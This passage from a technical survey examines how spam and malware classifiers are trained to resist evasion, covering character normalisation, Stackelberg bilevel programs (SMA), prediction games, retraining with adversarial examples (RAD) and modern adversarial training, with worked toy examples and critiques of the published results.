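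None of this stops an attacker from using a different thesaurus. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, object that most defences with mathematical guarantees unrealistically assume the owner knows the attacker's synonyms. Such guarantees cover only swaps on the owner's list. The attacks in Bouri and Saoud's own tests draw on three different sources of synonyms. The newer *S-GBT* (2026) still makes the assumption, defining a word's synonyms as its nearest neighbours in an embedding.

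### Lookalike characters

Merging has worked best on characters that look the same. Computers encode a Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" differently, but readers see the same letter, so there is little dispute about whether to merge them. Substituting lookalikes is effective against a neural network that does not merge them. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing 5% of the characters, about 14 per text, got 13% of AI-written texts past a detector, and replacing 20% got 41% past. The substitution also works outside the laboratory, since *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) found that lookalike and invisible characters survive delivery as text messages.

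In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much merging such characters helps a detector of AI-written text. Their normalisation procedure converts lookalikes to standard letters and deletes invisible characters. They trained eight versions of the detector, varying whether they normalised the training texts, the texts to be classified, or both. They then submitted these versions to a public test with 672,000 texts. The table shows the share of altered texts that three combinations caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

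| Training texts | Texts to be classified | Lookalike letters | Invisible spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| normalised | unchanged | 11% | 1% |
| unchanged | unchanged | 86% | 74% |
| unchanged | normalised | 97% | 97% |

The last combination caught as many altered texts as unaltered ones. The first failed because normalisation had turned the altered training texts into exact copies of the originals, and the researchers then removed the copies as duplicates. The detector was therefore trained without any lookalike letters before being tested on thousands of them.

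EBC converts the items in both training and classification. When Mady and colleagues normalised texts at both stages, they caught 94.5% of all the test texts, compared with 96.6% when they normalised only the texts to be classified. The difference is too small to show which approach is better, because three training runs of one version differed by as much as 10.7 points.

On two collections without such characters, normalising the incoming texts made no measurable difference, so this kind of merging avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with merging words. But the tests used only English, and Russian and Greek use the letters that the procedure replaces. Normalisation also had almost no effect on the other ten kinds of attack. Across the eight versions, the detectors caught between 76% and 90% of paraphrased texts.

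Merging becomes less reliable when a character has legitimate uses. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a detector of abusive gaming chat that always changes 1 to "i", 3 to "e", 4 to "a" and 7 to "t". This correctly turns "k1ll" into "kill", but it turns "ki1l" into "kiil" and 747 into "tat".

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, exempted numbers and web addresses from a similar normalisation procedure. Their classifier sorts harmful Polish text into five categories, and they tested it on 520 prompts altered in six ways. Normalisation reduced the average share of decisions changed by the alterations from 8.7% to 3.0%. Lookalike letters no longer changed any decision, but a heavy combination of alterations still changed 7.8%, down from 12.4%. As Górski and colleagues note, the procedure undoes alterations they made themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how well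 it would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

There is less evidence for phishing emails. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports that, after text preprocessing, five detectors correctly classified between 39% and 78% of the emails from one attack. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) recommends normalising characters in fraudulent text messages but leaves testing to future work.

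Large language models already treat some variants as equivalent without any merging. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports that lowercasing users' requests did not reduce the accuracy of any of 28 models. Typing errors did reduce accuracy, by amounts that varied widely between models. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

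Correcting misspelled words first may not help. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that detects and repairs them before four language models answer mathematics and yes/no questions. The method did not significantly restore the lost accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and it significantly lowered accuracy in one. With only 100 questions per combination, the test could have missed small gains. The researchers rejected two simpler repairs that rewrite every word the detector flags, because it flagged too many correct words.

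## How can a classifier be trained against attackers who respond to it?

Li and Vorobeychik's second defence, the Stackelberg multi-adversary model (SMA), also covers moves that merging does not prevent, such as deleting a word or adding harmless ones. During training, it computes how spammers would respond to a given set of weights and searches for the weights that perform best after those responses.

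In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and the followers see it before choosing their own. Here the filter's owner leads by fixing the weights, and the attackers follow. Each spam email in the training data is treated as the ideal instance of a separate attacker. The attacker responds with the lowest-cost evasion, or sends the email unchanged if no evasion fits within the cost budget.

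Treating training emails as ideal instances is a strong assumption, since many of them are already disguises meant for earlier filters.

### The owner's objective

Let w·x_i stand for the weighted sum of the features of training email i, and let x̃_i be what the spammer behind email i sends once the filter is in place. The owner chooses the weights that minimise

α × Σ_legitimate max(0, 1 + w·x_i) + (1 − α) × Σ_spam max(0, 1 − w·x̃_i) + λ × Σ |w_j|

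Both sums use the ordinary SVM loss, but the second applies it to each spam email after the spammer has responded to the classifier. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much false positives matter compared with false negatives. The last term is the l1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. The formula has no separate bias, but an owner can add one as the weight of a feature that always equals 1.

Without the attackers, this would be an ordinary SVM with an l1 penalty. They make the problem harder because x̃_i depends on w. The owner's minimisation contains a smaller minimisation for every attacker, which makes the problem bilevel (two-level).

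A small change in the filter can also change an attacker's response abruptly. For example, a spammer who can delete at most two words faces the toy filter with even weights, 1.2 for each of the five words. With a bias of −3.5, the email scores 0.1 after two deletions and is still blocked, so the spammer sends the original, which scores 2.5 and adds no loss. With a bias of −3.7, two deletions bring the score to −0.1, so the spammer makes them and the loss jumps to 1.1. Training methods that follow the slope of the loss downhill cannot detect such a jump in advance.

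The loss in Globerson and Roweis's deletion method has no jumps, because the method always assumes the worst deletion. For the same two filters, the loss would be 0.9 and 1.1. But the method also counts disguises that fail, which a self-interested spammer would have no reason to send.

### Turning responses into constraints

Li and Vorobeychik rewrite the two-level problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs are widely available. The program starts from a list of candidate attacks, each a complete set of feature values T_a that a spammer could send. For attacker i, candidate a has a known cost c_ai, and Q_ai is 1 if that cost is within the budget and 0 otherwise.

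Two kinds of yes/no variable describe what happens under a given set of weights. The variable r_a is 1 if candidate a gets past the filter. The variable z_ai is 1 if attacker i picks candidate a. Four constraints tie them together:

1. Each attacker picks exactly one candidate: Σ_a z_ai = 1.
2. The value of r_a must agree with the candidate's score: (1 − 2r_a) × (w·T_a) ≥ 0. A candidate with a positive score must have r_a = 0, and one with a negative score must have r_a = 1.
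3. The attacker's pick must cost no more than any candidate b that gets through: Σ_a z_ai c_ai ≤ c_bi + M(1 − r_b). M is a very large number. If the filter blocks b, M makes the right-hand side so large that the constraint has no effect.
4. The score of the email that attacker i sends is e_i = Σ_a z_ai × w·(Q_ai T_a + (1 − Q_ai)x_i). If the pick is within budget, this is the score of the disguise. Otherwise it is the score of the original email.

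The published programs use the opposite sign convention, in which a positive score means harmless. The constraints above follow the objective.

Constraints 2 and 4 still multiply variables by each other, which a linear program doesn't allow. One factor is always 0 or 1, though, so a standard trick removes the product. For the product of z_ai and the weight w_j, the program adds a new variable m with two pairs of limits:

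−M z_ai ≤ m ≤ M z_ai

w_j − M(1 − z_ai) ≤ m ≤ w_j + M(1 − z_ai)

The first pair forces m to be 0 when z_ai is 0, and the second pair forces m to equal w_j when z_ai is 1, so m always equals the product. Every expression is linear. The same method handles r_a.

The optimization program that Li and Vorobeychik printed in full in 2018 doesn't require the attacker's chosen edit to succeed. Constraint 3 requires only that it cost no more than any successful attack. Suppose the list contains one edit that costs 1 and fails, and another that costs 2 and succeeds. The solver may assign the attacker either one, and it will assign the one that fails because that gives the filter's owner a lower loss. The filter then looks safer than it is. To fix this, the program would need the constraint z_ai ≤ r_a and an extra option, with a cost just above the budget, that represents giving up. The accompanying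 text makes the intention clear, so the omission may be only in the printed version.

### Adding attacks as they turn up

A complete list of candidates would be far too long. With n yes/no features there are 2^n possible emails, so training against m attackers would take on the order of m × 2^n constraints, as Li and Vorobeychik told a NeurIPS reviewer. For 100 attackers and 30 features, that is more than 100 billion constraints.

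They shorten the program in two ways. To reduce the number of attackers, they sort the spam emails into about 100 clusters and let the average of each cluster stand for all its members. To reduce the number of candidates, they start with a few random attacks and add others only when an attacker would use them:

1. Solve the program with the current list of attacks.
2. For each representative attacker, search for the cheapest evasion of the resulting filter, using the adapted version of Lowd and Meek's search.
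3. Add any new attacks to the list and return to step 1. Stop when there are none.

In this example, a filter trains on two emails, the five-word spam and the newsletter with "free", "offer" and "click". The bias is fixed at −1, λ is small, and the spammer can make only one deletion. The list of attacks starts empty.

| Round | Weights after solving | Spammer's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pills" 2, all others 0 | delete "pills" |
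| 2 | "today" 2, all others 0 | delete "today" |
| 3 | "pills" 1.1, "today" 1.1, all others 0 | give up |

In the first two rounds, the filter scores the original spam at 1 and the newsletter at −1, which is as good as the objective requires, but one deletion defeats it. By the third round, the list includes both deletions. Splitting the weight between two words raises the l1 penalty slightly, from 2λ to 2.2λ, but the spam still scores 0.1 after either deletion. The procedure produces this split even though the objective doesn't explicitly require even weights. It leaves "free", "offer" and "click" at zero because the newsletter uses them. If the spammer could make two deletions, the disguised spam would have exactly the newsletter's features, and no weights could separate them.

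The 2014 paper claims a locally optimal solution, one that small changes can't improve. The 2018 version calls the approach exact and says it computes an optimal solution. That is a fair description of the full program, which lists every possible attack, but not of what the algorithm finds, because the attack search is only approximate and has no guarantee at all under the equivalence cost. Clustering also changes the problem, because averaging several emails with yes/no features usually gives fractional values, such as 0.4 for "pills", that no real email can have.

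Even a perfect attack search wouldn't guarantee the best filter, so it is safer to claim only that the result is locally optimal. Suppose that, under some untried filter, the listed attack would score −5 and an easier attack missing from the list would score −0.1. The spammer would use the easier attack, for a loss of 1.1, but the program would calculate a loss of 6 from the listed one. The algorithm may therefore never try that filter, and so never find the easier attack.

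### Attackers who want more than to get through

SMA's 2014 attacker makes the cheapest change that works and so tends to end up only just on the harmless side. In the 2018 version, Li and Vorobeychik add a second kind of attacker, who also cares how harmless the email looks. This attacker minimises

min(0, score of x′) + c(x′, x)

where x is the ideal instance. A blocked email earns nothing, however close it comes. Once an email passes, every further point off the score is worth as much as one unit of cost. There is no fixed budget, because an attacker for whom no evasion pays will simply keep the original. Attackers of both kinds know the filter and its scores, whereas the 2014 attackers had to learn about it from a limited number of test messages.

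On the even toy filter with a bias of −3, suppose each deletion adds a penalty of 0.5. The first kind of attacker deletes three words, which brings the score to −0.6, and stops. The second kind deletes all five, which brings the score to −3 and adds 2.5 in penalties. The total is −0.5, which is lower, and so better for the attacker, than the total of 0 for sending the original.

The second formula is awkward to minimise, so Li and Vorobeychik drop the "min" and use score + cost instead. If the email that minimises this sum doesn't pass the filter, the attacker keeps the original. The calculation is easy when the filter is linear and each word has its own cost. The attacker then changes a word whenever that lowers the score by more than the cost of changing it.

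The shortcut can return an evasion that is not worthwhile under the full formula, although they state that, for a convex score and continuous features, it returns either the best evasion or, if none is worthwhile, the original. If each deletion on the toy filter costs 1, deleting all five words gives a total of −3 + 5 = 2 by the full formula, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. The shortcut gives the original a total of 3, so the attacker deletes the words. This can also happen with continuous features and the kind of cost function they assume. The mistake is a cautious one, since it makes the owner train against attackers who are too eager to evade, and comparing the final total with 0 would correct it.

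### Brückner and Scheffer's prediction games

The tests compared SMA mainly with methods by Brückner and Scheffer. Their *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009) models a filter owner and a spammer who move at the same time. It identifies conditions under which the game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. The owner can rely on that equilibrium only if the spammer also plays it and knows nothing about the filter, but a spammer can learn about the filter by sending test messages. Their *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011) therefore lets the owner move first.

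Both games drop the assumption that whatever hurts the classifier's owner helps the attacker. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam without blocking real mail, and these goals aren't exact opposites. Training a filter as if the attacker only wanted to hurt the provider can therefore be too pessimistic.

In the 2011 game a single follower represents all senders, legitimate and abusive. The follower wants low scores and pays for moving an email's features from x to x′ in proportion to the squared distance between them:

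sender's cost = loss from a high score + (ρ/2) × Σ (x′_j − x_j)²

A large ρ penalizes changes heavily. Two-level problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid most of the difficulty by letting features take any value. If the sender's loss is also a smooth convex function of the score, each email has exactly one best response, given by a formula that shifts the features in proportion to the weights. The owner's problem then has a single level, and standard solvers can find a locally optimal filter.

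In the version with a linear loss, the sender subtracts w_j/ρ from each feature j. With ρ = 10 and the original toy weights, "pills" goes from 1 to 0.6 and each of the other four words from 1 to 0.95, which lowers the score by 1.7. No real email can have these fractional values, and the same subtraction would give a legitimate email without "pills" a value of −0.4 for that word.

Because every score falls by the same amount, training against this sender is equivalent to requiring a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail. With a logistic loss, a sender whose email already scores low has little reason to change it, so in one test, with the lowest ρ tried, the model altered about 32 words per spam email and only 3 per legitimate one.

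Unlike most researchers on evasion, Brückner and Scheffer tested filters against real spammers' later behaviour. They sorted four email collections by date, trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails drawn from the oldest 4,000, and tested it on all later emails. They repeated this 20 times and split each test period into 20 parts. The table shows in how many of the 80 parts the logistic Stackelberg filter had a significantly higher or lower F-measure than each alternative. The F-measure combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked mail that is really spam.

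| Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 |
| Stackelberg game with a purely hostile sender | 48 | 9 |
| Stackelberg game with a linear loss | 23 | 10 |
| Simultaneous (Nash) game | 16 | 14 |

Modeling the sender as self-interested worked better than modeling the sender as purely hostile. The order of moves mattered much less, since the Stackelberg and Nash filters performed almost equally well. Most methods performed alike on TREC 2007, which covers only about three months, probably because spam had little time to change. The game-theoretic filters' advantage over ordinary filters shrank as the training set grew to 3,200 emails, while the extra computing time increased. Part of the benefit may therefore come from reducing overfitting to a small training set rather than from predicting what spammers will do.

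### SMA against its rivals

Li and Vorobeychik ran SMA through the same tests as EBC, with weaker and stronger attackers, and compared it with an ordinary SVM and the linear and logistic Stackelberg games. SMA had the lowest error in every case, even on Ling-spam, where EBC was weak.

SMA's success in this test is partly due to the test's design, because the simulated attackers choose their disguises with the same search and the same kind of cost function that SMA uses in training. The Stackelberg games model a sender who changes every feature by a fractional amount, but the test uses one who adds or removes whole words. The result is good evidence that a classifier's owner does better with a correct model of the attacker than with a wrong one. It doesn't show how SMA would perform against real spammers a year later, which Brückner and Scheffer measured for their own method.

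The 2018 version adds a stronger baseline, an SVM with an infinity-norm penalty, which naturally suits an attacker whose total change is limited. Li and Vorobeychik report that SMA significantly outperformed this baseline too. The different assumptions about attackers give some reasons to expect this. The theory behind the penalty assumes that features can change by any amount within the limit, and that the attacker makes the full change allowed whether or not the attack succeeds. SMA's attackers switch yes/no features and give up when evasion would require too much change, so the classifier's owner doesn't sacrifice accuracy to guard against attacks that nobody would carry out.

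The two papers describe their UCI data differently, so the later UCI results can't count as a repetition of the earlier ones. One of the descriptions may be wrong, or the papers may have used different data.

SMA used more features against stronger attackers. On Ling-spam, the number of non-zero weights rose as attackers were allowed more test messages, and the other data sets showed the same trend. The toy filter likewise went from one word to two. These results support the claim that an owner under attack should keep more features. They are clearer evidence than the disputed error curves because the number of features came from the training objective rather than from a rule for reading a nearly flat graph.

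The number of clusters did not matter much. With 80 to 100 clusters, SMA's error was already close to its best, and training took far less time than with more. Li and Vorobeychik suspect that their data contain few distinct kinds of attacker. The small number of features may be another reason, since emails described by only a few words often look identical. A filter with a large vocabulary might need many more clusters. Li and Vorobeychik also grouped emails by ordinary distance rather than by the equivalence cost, so two spam emails that differ only in using "cash" or "money" can land in different clusters, even though their senders consider them the same message.

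### When two attacks cost the same

SMA implicitly assumes that attackers break ties in the classifier owner's favour. Suppose two disguises carry the same penalty for an attacker, but one would score −0.1 and the other −2. Both get through, but the second adds more to the owner's loss. The solver sets the variable for the attacker's choice to minimise that loss, so it picks the first. This is known as the optimistic assumption that an indifferent follower (the attacker) does what suits the leader (the owner). Ties are common when every edit carries the same penalty, and spammers have no reason to break them in the owner's favour.

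Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, make the opposite assumption. The classifier's owner minimises the loss under whichever of the attacker's best responses is worst for the owner. Brückner and Scheffer had started from the same pessimistic formula, but their attacker had only one best response for each email, so the pessimism made no difference. Benfield and colleagues require neither a convex loss nor a unique best response. Their attacker controls how often each word appears in newly generated emails, rather than editing particular ones. They replace the jump between 0 and 1 with a smooth curve so that the solver can use derivatives.

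They tested the method on emails from 1993 to 2007 and on Amazon reviews, some of them fake. It predicted later data more accurately than Brückner and Scheffer's model, which they take as a sign that dropping the assumptions makes the model more realistic. Ties between the attacker's best responses may not explain the improvement. Their proof that such ties can occur uses two settings that generate the same email, so the choice between them makes no difference to the classifier's owner. Their model also has no penalty for changing words and no ideal instance that the attacker tries to stay close to. The attacker can therefore delete the whole offer with no more penalty than for replacing "cash" with "money".

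Researchers are still finding faster ways to solve such problems. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) extends a pessimistic spam model and tests it on collections that include 37,822 emails from TREC 2006 and 33,715 from Enron. Like Brückner and Scheffer, it assumes that everyone who writes an email wants it delivered.

### How large a filter can SMA train?

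The 2014 paper says that clustering and the growing list of attacks allow SMA to handle problems of realistic size, but its creators soon gave a lower estimate. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, 2016) puts the limit at 10 to 30 features, and the 2018 version says "dozens". Both versions use the limit to argue for retraining with adversarial examples (RAD), which gives up the two-level program. There is little reason to think they were unfair to SMA, since the researchers were describing their own earlier work.

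The two shortcuts reduce the number of attackers and candidate attacks, but the program still has a yes/no variable for each pair of attacker and candidate, and each variable adds one product per feature. With 100 attackers, 200 candidates and 30 features, that makes 20,000 variables and 600,000 products. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the size of the program.

A few dozen features might be enough for a detector based on a short list of tests, but the word filters in Biggio and colleagues' experiments used up to 20,000. To train a spam filter with SMA, the owner would first have to discard almost the entire vocabulary, although Li and Vorobeychik themselves argue that aggressive feature reduction makes evasion easier. SMA can then balance the weights of the 30 remaining words, but it can't give weight to a synonym the owner has dropped.

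## Can repeated retraining give the same protection with more features?

SMA is limited to a few dozen features because it solves for the weights and every attacker's response together. Retraining with adversarial examples (RAD), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2016, alternates between the two. The owner trains an ordinary classifier, works out how attackers would evade it, adds those evasions to the training data and trains again. Neither step needs a special solver, so RAD works with any learning algorithm and with thousands of features.

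Owners of spam filters have long retrained them on new spam as it arrives. Li and Vorobeychik consider this a weak defence, because spammers adapt quickly and people have to label many new emails each time. They also see little benefit in adding simulated evasions and retraining only once, because attackers can respond to the new classifier. RAD therefore repeats both steps until the attackers have no new response.

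### The retraining loop

RAD has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the original data plus any evasions added so far.
2. For each malicious item in the original data, search for the attacker's best evasion of this classifier. If no evasion is worthwhile, the attacker sends the original.
3. Add every evasion that the data don't yet contain, with the label "malicious".
4. Return to step 1, or stop if step 3 added nothing.

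With yes/no features, the number of possible emails is finite, so the retraining loop must stop. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it took between 5 and 20 rounds when it ran to the end. With continuous features, the search could keep finding slightly different evasions, so the owner may have to limit the number of rounds or stop once the weights barely change.

The example used for SMA shows how the two methods differ. The filter trains on the five-word spam and the newsletter with "free", "offer" and "click". Its bias is fixed at −1, and the spammer can delete one word.

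| Round | Weights after training | Spammer's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pills" 2, all others 0 | delete "pills" |
| 2 | "today" 2, all others 0 | delete "today" |
| 3 | "pills" 2, "today" 2, all others 0 | give up |

The first two rounds match SMA's, but in the third SMA gave each word a weight of only 1.1. RAD treats both disguises as ordinary spam, so it trains the filter to give each a score of at least 1. SMA only has to keep them above 0, because the spammer then gives up and sends the original. RAD's extra margin does no harm here, but in a filter with less room between spam and legitimate mail, it could cause false positives while guarding against disguises that nobody would send.

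### Changing one feature at a time

For step 2, Li and colleagues use the attacker who minimises score + cost, and find its attacks with a search called coordinate greedy. The search picks a feature at random, changes it if that lowers the total, and repeats until the total hardly falls. It needs only the score and cost of each candidate, so it can attack any classifier.

When features are continuous and the score and cost are smooth convex functions, this search finds the best evasion. With yes/no features, it can get stuck where no single change helps but a combination would, as can happen with cross-substitution. Suppose "cash" has a weight of 0.8 and "money" a weight of 0.1, replacing "cash" with "money" has no cost, and either edit alone costs 1. Deleting "cash" raises the total of score and cost by 0.2 and adding "money" raises it by 1.1, so the search makes neither change, even though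 making both would lower the total by 0.7.

Li and colleagues therefore run the search from several random starting points. In this example, about half of random starts lead to the swap. If an email had ten independent swaps like this one, only about one start in a thousand would lead to all ten.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the probability of missing the best evasion fell quickly towards zero as they added restarts. However, their main experiments used the cost function

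c(x′, x) = exp(κ × √(1 + Σ (x′_j − x_j)²))

where κ sets how expensive changes are. This cost depends only on the total amount of change, so no swap was free, and the search had an easier task than in the example.

### Why the training loss is an upper bound

Let L_attack(w) be the loss of a classifier with weights w after every attacker has responded to it. It includes the loss on legitimate items, the loss on each attacker's response and the penalty on the weights. Let L_train(w) be the loss on RAD's enlarged training data, with the same penalty. Let w* be the weights when the loop stops.

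1. For each attacker, L_train(w*) counts the loss on the original item and on every evasion that the loop added.
2. Because the loop has stopped, the attacker's best response to w* is already among those items.
3. No loss is below zero, so dropping the attacker's other items can't increase the sum. What remains is L_attack(w*), which is therefore no higher than L_train(w*).
4. The lowest achievable loss under attack can't be higher than the loss of this particular classifier.

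Together, these steps give

min L_attack(w) ≤ L_attack(w*) ≤ L_train(w*)

Li and colleagues state only that the first quantity is no higher than the last. The middle quantity matters more to an owner because it is the loss of the classifier they have.

The proof holds only if the loop ends on its own. If the owner stops it early, the attacker's best response to the final classifier may be missing from the data. The owner must also keep every added evasion at full weight. A spam email with 20 added disguises then counts 21 times in training, which pushes the classifier towards blocking legitimate mail. Removing some disguises or giving them less weight would restore the balance, but Li and colleagues point out that this would void the guarantee.

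The third requirement is that the search finds the response the attacker will really use. It can fail if the search is too weak, or if two evasions are equally good and the attacker picks the other one. For a weak search, Li and colleagues prove a looser bound that counts errors. If there are B attackers and the search misses the best response with probability q, the lowest achievable loss exceeds the final training loss by at most

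δ = Bq + ½ × (√(ln² p − 8Bq × ln p) − ln p)

with a probability of at least 1 − p. With 1,000 attackers, a 1% chance of missing and p = 0.05, δ is about 19 errors. Ten of these are the misses the owner should expect, and the rest allow for bad luck.

### Why a bound is not a guarantee

An upper bound can be true but too high to be useful. If the spammer in the example could make two deletions, no weights could separate the spam from the newsletter. RAD would stop with a high training loss and the inequality would still hold, so the owner has to check the final loss. A low loss is good evidence of robustness on the training emails against the assumed attacker, but a high one is harder to interpret because it may come mostly from disguises that attackers no longer use.

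RAD also doesn't search for the classifier with the lowest bound. Each round minimises the loss on the evasions collected so far, which depend on the classifiers trained in earlier rounds. The bound covers only the training data, so the owner still needs to test the classifier on new items.

### From 30 features to 2,000

To compare RAD with SMA, Li and colleagues had to limit the Enron data to 30 yes/no features. RAD's F-measure was nearly as high as SMA's, particularly when the attacker's penalty for changing features was fairly high, and RAD ran much faster. Attackers evaded an ordinary SVM far more easily. Li and colleagues describe RAD as almost indistinguishable from the optimum, but SMA's solution is at best locally optimal. The comparison shows that RAD can perform about as well as a strong alternative on a small problem.

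They then used 2,000 word features from Enron and the 784 pixels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network with three hidden layers, with and without RAD. The ordinary classifiers became less accurate as the attacker's penalty for making changes fell, while the retrained ones stayed accurate at almost every penalty level.

The neural network was harder to evade than the linear classifiers when the features were word frequencies, but easier when they were yes/no values, so a more complex classifier isn't necessarily safer. RAD helped in both cases. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, a 2022 study of attacks on malware detectors, used this kind of iterative retraining because no other defence suited every type of model it tested.

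On data without evasions, RAD was never significantly worse than ordinary training and sometimes did better, even though it gives malicious items extra weight. But the main comparison used the digit images, which Li and colleagues found much easier to separate than the Enron emails, so it is weak evidence that a spam filter could use RAD without blocking more legitimate mail.

### When the owner assumes the wrong attacker

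Most of these tests used the same simulated attacker in training and testing, which favours RAD as it did SMA. In one exception, the test attackers on Enron could swap equivalent features without penalty, while the owner trained with the exponential cost. Li and colleagues report that RAD was robust to this mistake, possibly because a swap combines a deletion and an insertion, and the training already covers both. If the result holds elsewhere, an owner could get some protection against cross-substitution without listing equivalence classes.

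A harder test of RAD is whether it works against people. The experiment by Ke and colleagues provided data for this test by having 265 crowd workers edit spam to get it past a filter. They completed 482 tasks and earned $1 to $5 for each, depending on their best score. A blocked submission scored zero, and one that passed scored 100 × e^(−1.5c), where c was its cost, so a cost of 1 reduced the score from 100 to about 22.

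RAD's simulated attacker knows the filter and weighs each change against the penalty for making it, while the participants had to guess. They made nearly 48 edits per submission, adding more words than they deleted, and the filter still blocked 77% of submissions. With practice they got more emails through, but their scores on those emails showed little sign of improving. They seem to have learned how to pass the filter, but not how to do it with fewer changes.

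In the tasks with random wrong answers, learning was even harder, and the share of blocked submissions rose to 82%. After a wrong answer, the odds that the next submission would fail were more than 20 times higher. Most submissions should have been blocked, so a wrong answer usually made a bad disguise look successful. Ke and colleagues therefore recommend a little randomness, though it also makes the filter less accurate on ordinary mail.

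The researchers used the data to build a model of how people edit. For each of the filter's 500 words, one SVM predicts whether the participant will change it in the next submission, based on the last two submissions, the feedback and the participant's demographics. A second set of SVMs predicts whether the participant will replace a deleted word. With a reliable filter, the model predicted an average score of 29.9, and the actual average was 26.9. With a noisy filter, it predicted 20.8, and the actual average was 20.3.

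Li and colleagues then replaced the optimising attacker in RAD with this model. They trained an SVM on Enron emails and tested it on the ten original emails and the participants' actual disguises. The retrained SVM was significantly more robust than the ordinary one. People were also much less successful than the optimising attacker, so Li and colleagues concluded that automated attacks probably overstate the risk in many settings.

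The test has two weaknesses. The model came from the same experiment as the disguises, so it may have learned habits specific to those ten emails. The participants had also designed their disguises for Ke and colleagues' naive Bayes filter (Li and colleagues call it an SVM). They had no chance to respond to the retrained classifier, although RAD is meant for attackers who do.

### Adversarial training today

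Adversarial training, now a standard defence for neural networks, also trains a classifier on attacks against itself. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, write its goal as

min over w of the average of [max over x′ in Δ(x) of loss(x′, y)]

where Δ(x) contains every permitted alteration of item x. The inner maximum assumes an attacker who does as much damage as possible, whereas RAD accepts any model of the attacker, including one based on human behaviour. Many versions of adversarial training also generate new attacks during each small training step, rather than finishing a classifier before attacking it. Li and Vorobeychik note that this loses RAD's guarantee, particularly when the altered items replace the originals.

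McFadden and colleagues' own method is closer to RAD. In each of 15 rounds, they train a program to evade an Android malware detector by inserting code from harmless apps into malware. They then add all the new evasions to the training data and retrain the detector. They compare this learned attack with a simpler greedy one that always inserts the code with the largest effect on the detector's score. The table shows each attack's average success rate against seven types of detector when the attacker has full access to the detector.

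| Attack used in retraining | Success of the learned attack | Success of the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy | 62.4% | 35.6% |

McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because the greedy attack keeps choosing similar code and the detector therefore sees few kinds of evasion. They also found that the number of new evasions dropped sharply after five rounds unless they gave the attack more training. This matters for RAD's stopping rule because a weak search can run out of new evasions when a better attacker would still find some.

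The average F-measure on unaltered apps in the first month fell from 80.4% to 74.8%. Sec-SVM, the detector with limits on its weights, fell much further, from 78.7% to 60.8%. But over three years, the retrained detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, perhaps because the added evasions resembled some later malware.

Retraining protected much less against changes it had not covered. When McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with half of the available code fragments, the learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time using the same half and 91.3% of the time using all of them. The two kinds of wrong assumption may therefore have very different consequences. RAD coped when the owner misjudged the cost of known changes, but these detectors failed when attackers could make changes the owner had left out.

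*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports a similar limit for a Windows malware detector that converts files into images. One attack makes tiny changes to all the pixels, without producing a working file, and always evaded the undefended detector. Adversarial training reduced its success rate to as little as 3.2%. A second attack rewrites working programs, and training reduced its success rate from 13% to between 3% and 5%. But training on the program attack gave no protection against the pixel attack, and the reverse gave no consistent protection.

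Adversarially altering only the most recent malware for training made each monthly update take about three times as long and hardly affected normal detection. Altering the older malware as well made updates take 77 times as long and reduced detection of unaltered malware by 32 to 44 percentage points, but improved robustness only slightly.

Training on larger changes can also reduce accuracy. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) trained a model on attacks that alter a few bytes of a file. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99% to 97% when training covered changes to 10 bytes, and below 90% when it covered 15. More efficient defences may protect almost as well. In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), 28.6% of attacks succeeded against adversarial training, compared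 with 34.4% against a method that was 5.7 times as efficient.

The number of features is no longer the main obstacle. *DeepTrust* describes a contest that offered 1,461,078 yes/no Drebin features, and the winning entry trained on altered apps. A more lasting problem is that malware and harmless apps both change, so owners have to keep updating their detectors. McFadden and colleagues found that ordinary updates with newly labelled apps weakened a hardened detector, raising the success rate of a fixed attack from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding one round of adversarial retraining to each update kept that rate at 0.6%, with almost the same detection performance as ordinary updates alone.

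## Should weight go to the features that are hardest to fake?

Even weighting treats every feature as equally easy to change, but real features usually aren't. A spammer selling pills can drop "today" from an email without losing sales, but won't sell many pills without mentioning them. Giving all five words of the toy filter the same weight therefore shifts weight from the word the spammer most needs to words the spammer can drop.

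Suppose, as before, that deleting "pills" costs the spammer 5 and deleting any other word costs 1. Evading the original filter then costs 5, because the spammer has to delete "pills". Evading the even filter takes more deletions but costs only 3, because the spammer can keep "pills" and delete three other words.

### Weight per unit of cost

For a linear classifier, the remedy follows from the same reasoning as the infinity-norm penalty. Changing feature i by one unit costs a_i and lowers the score by at most |w_i|, so

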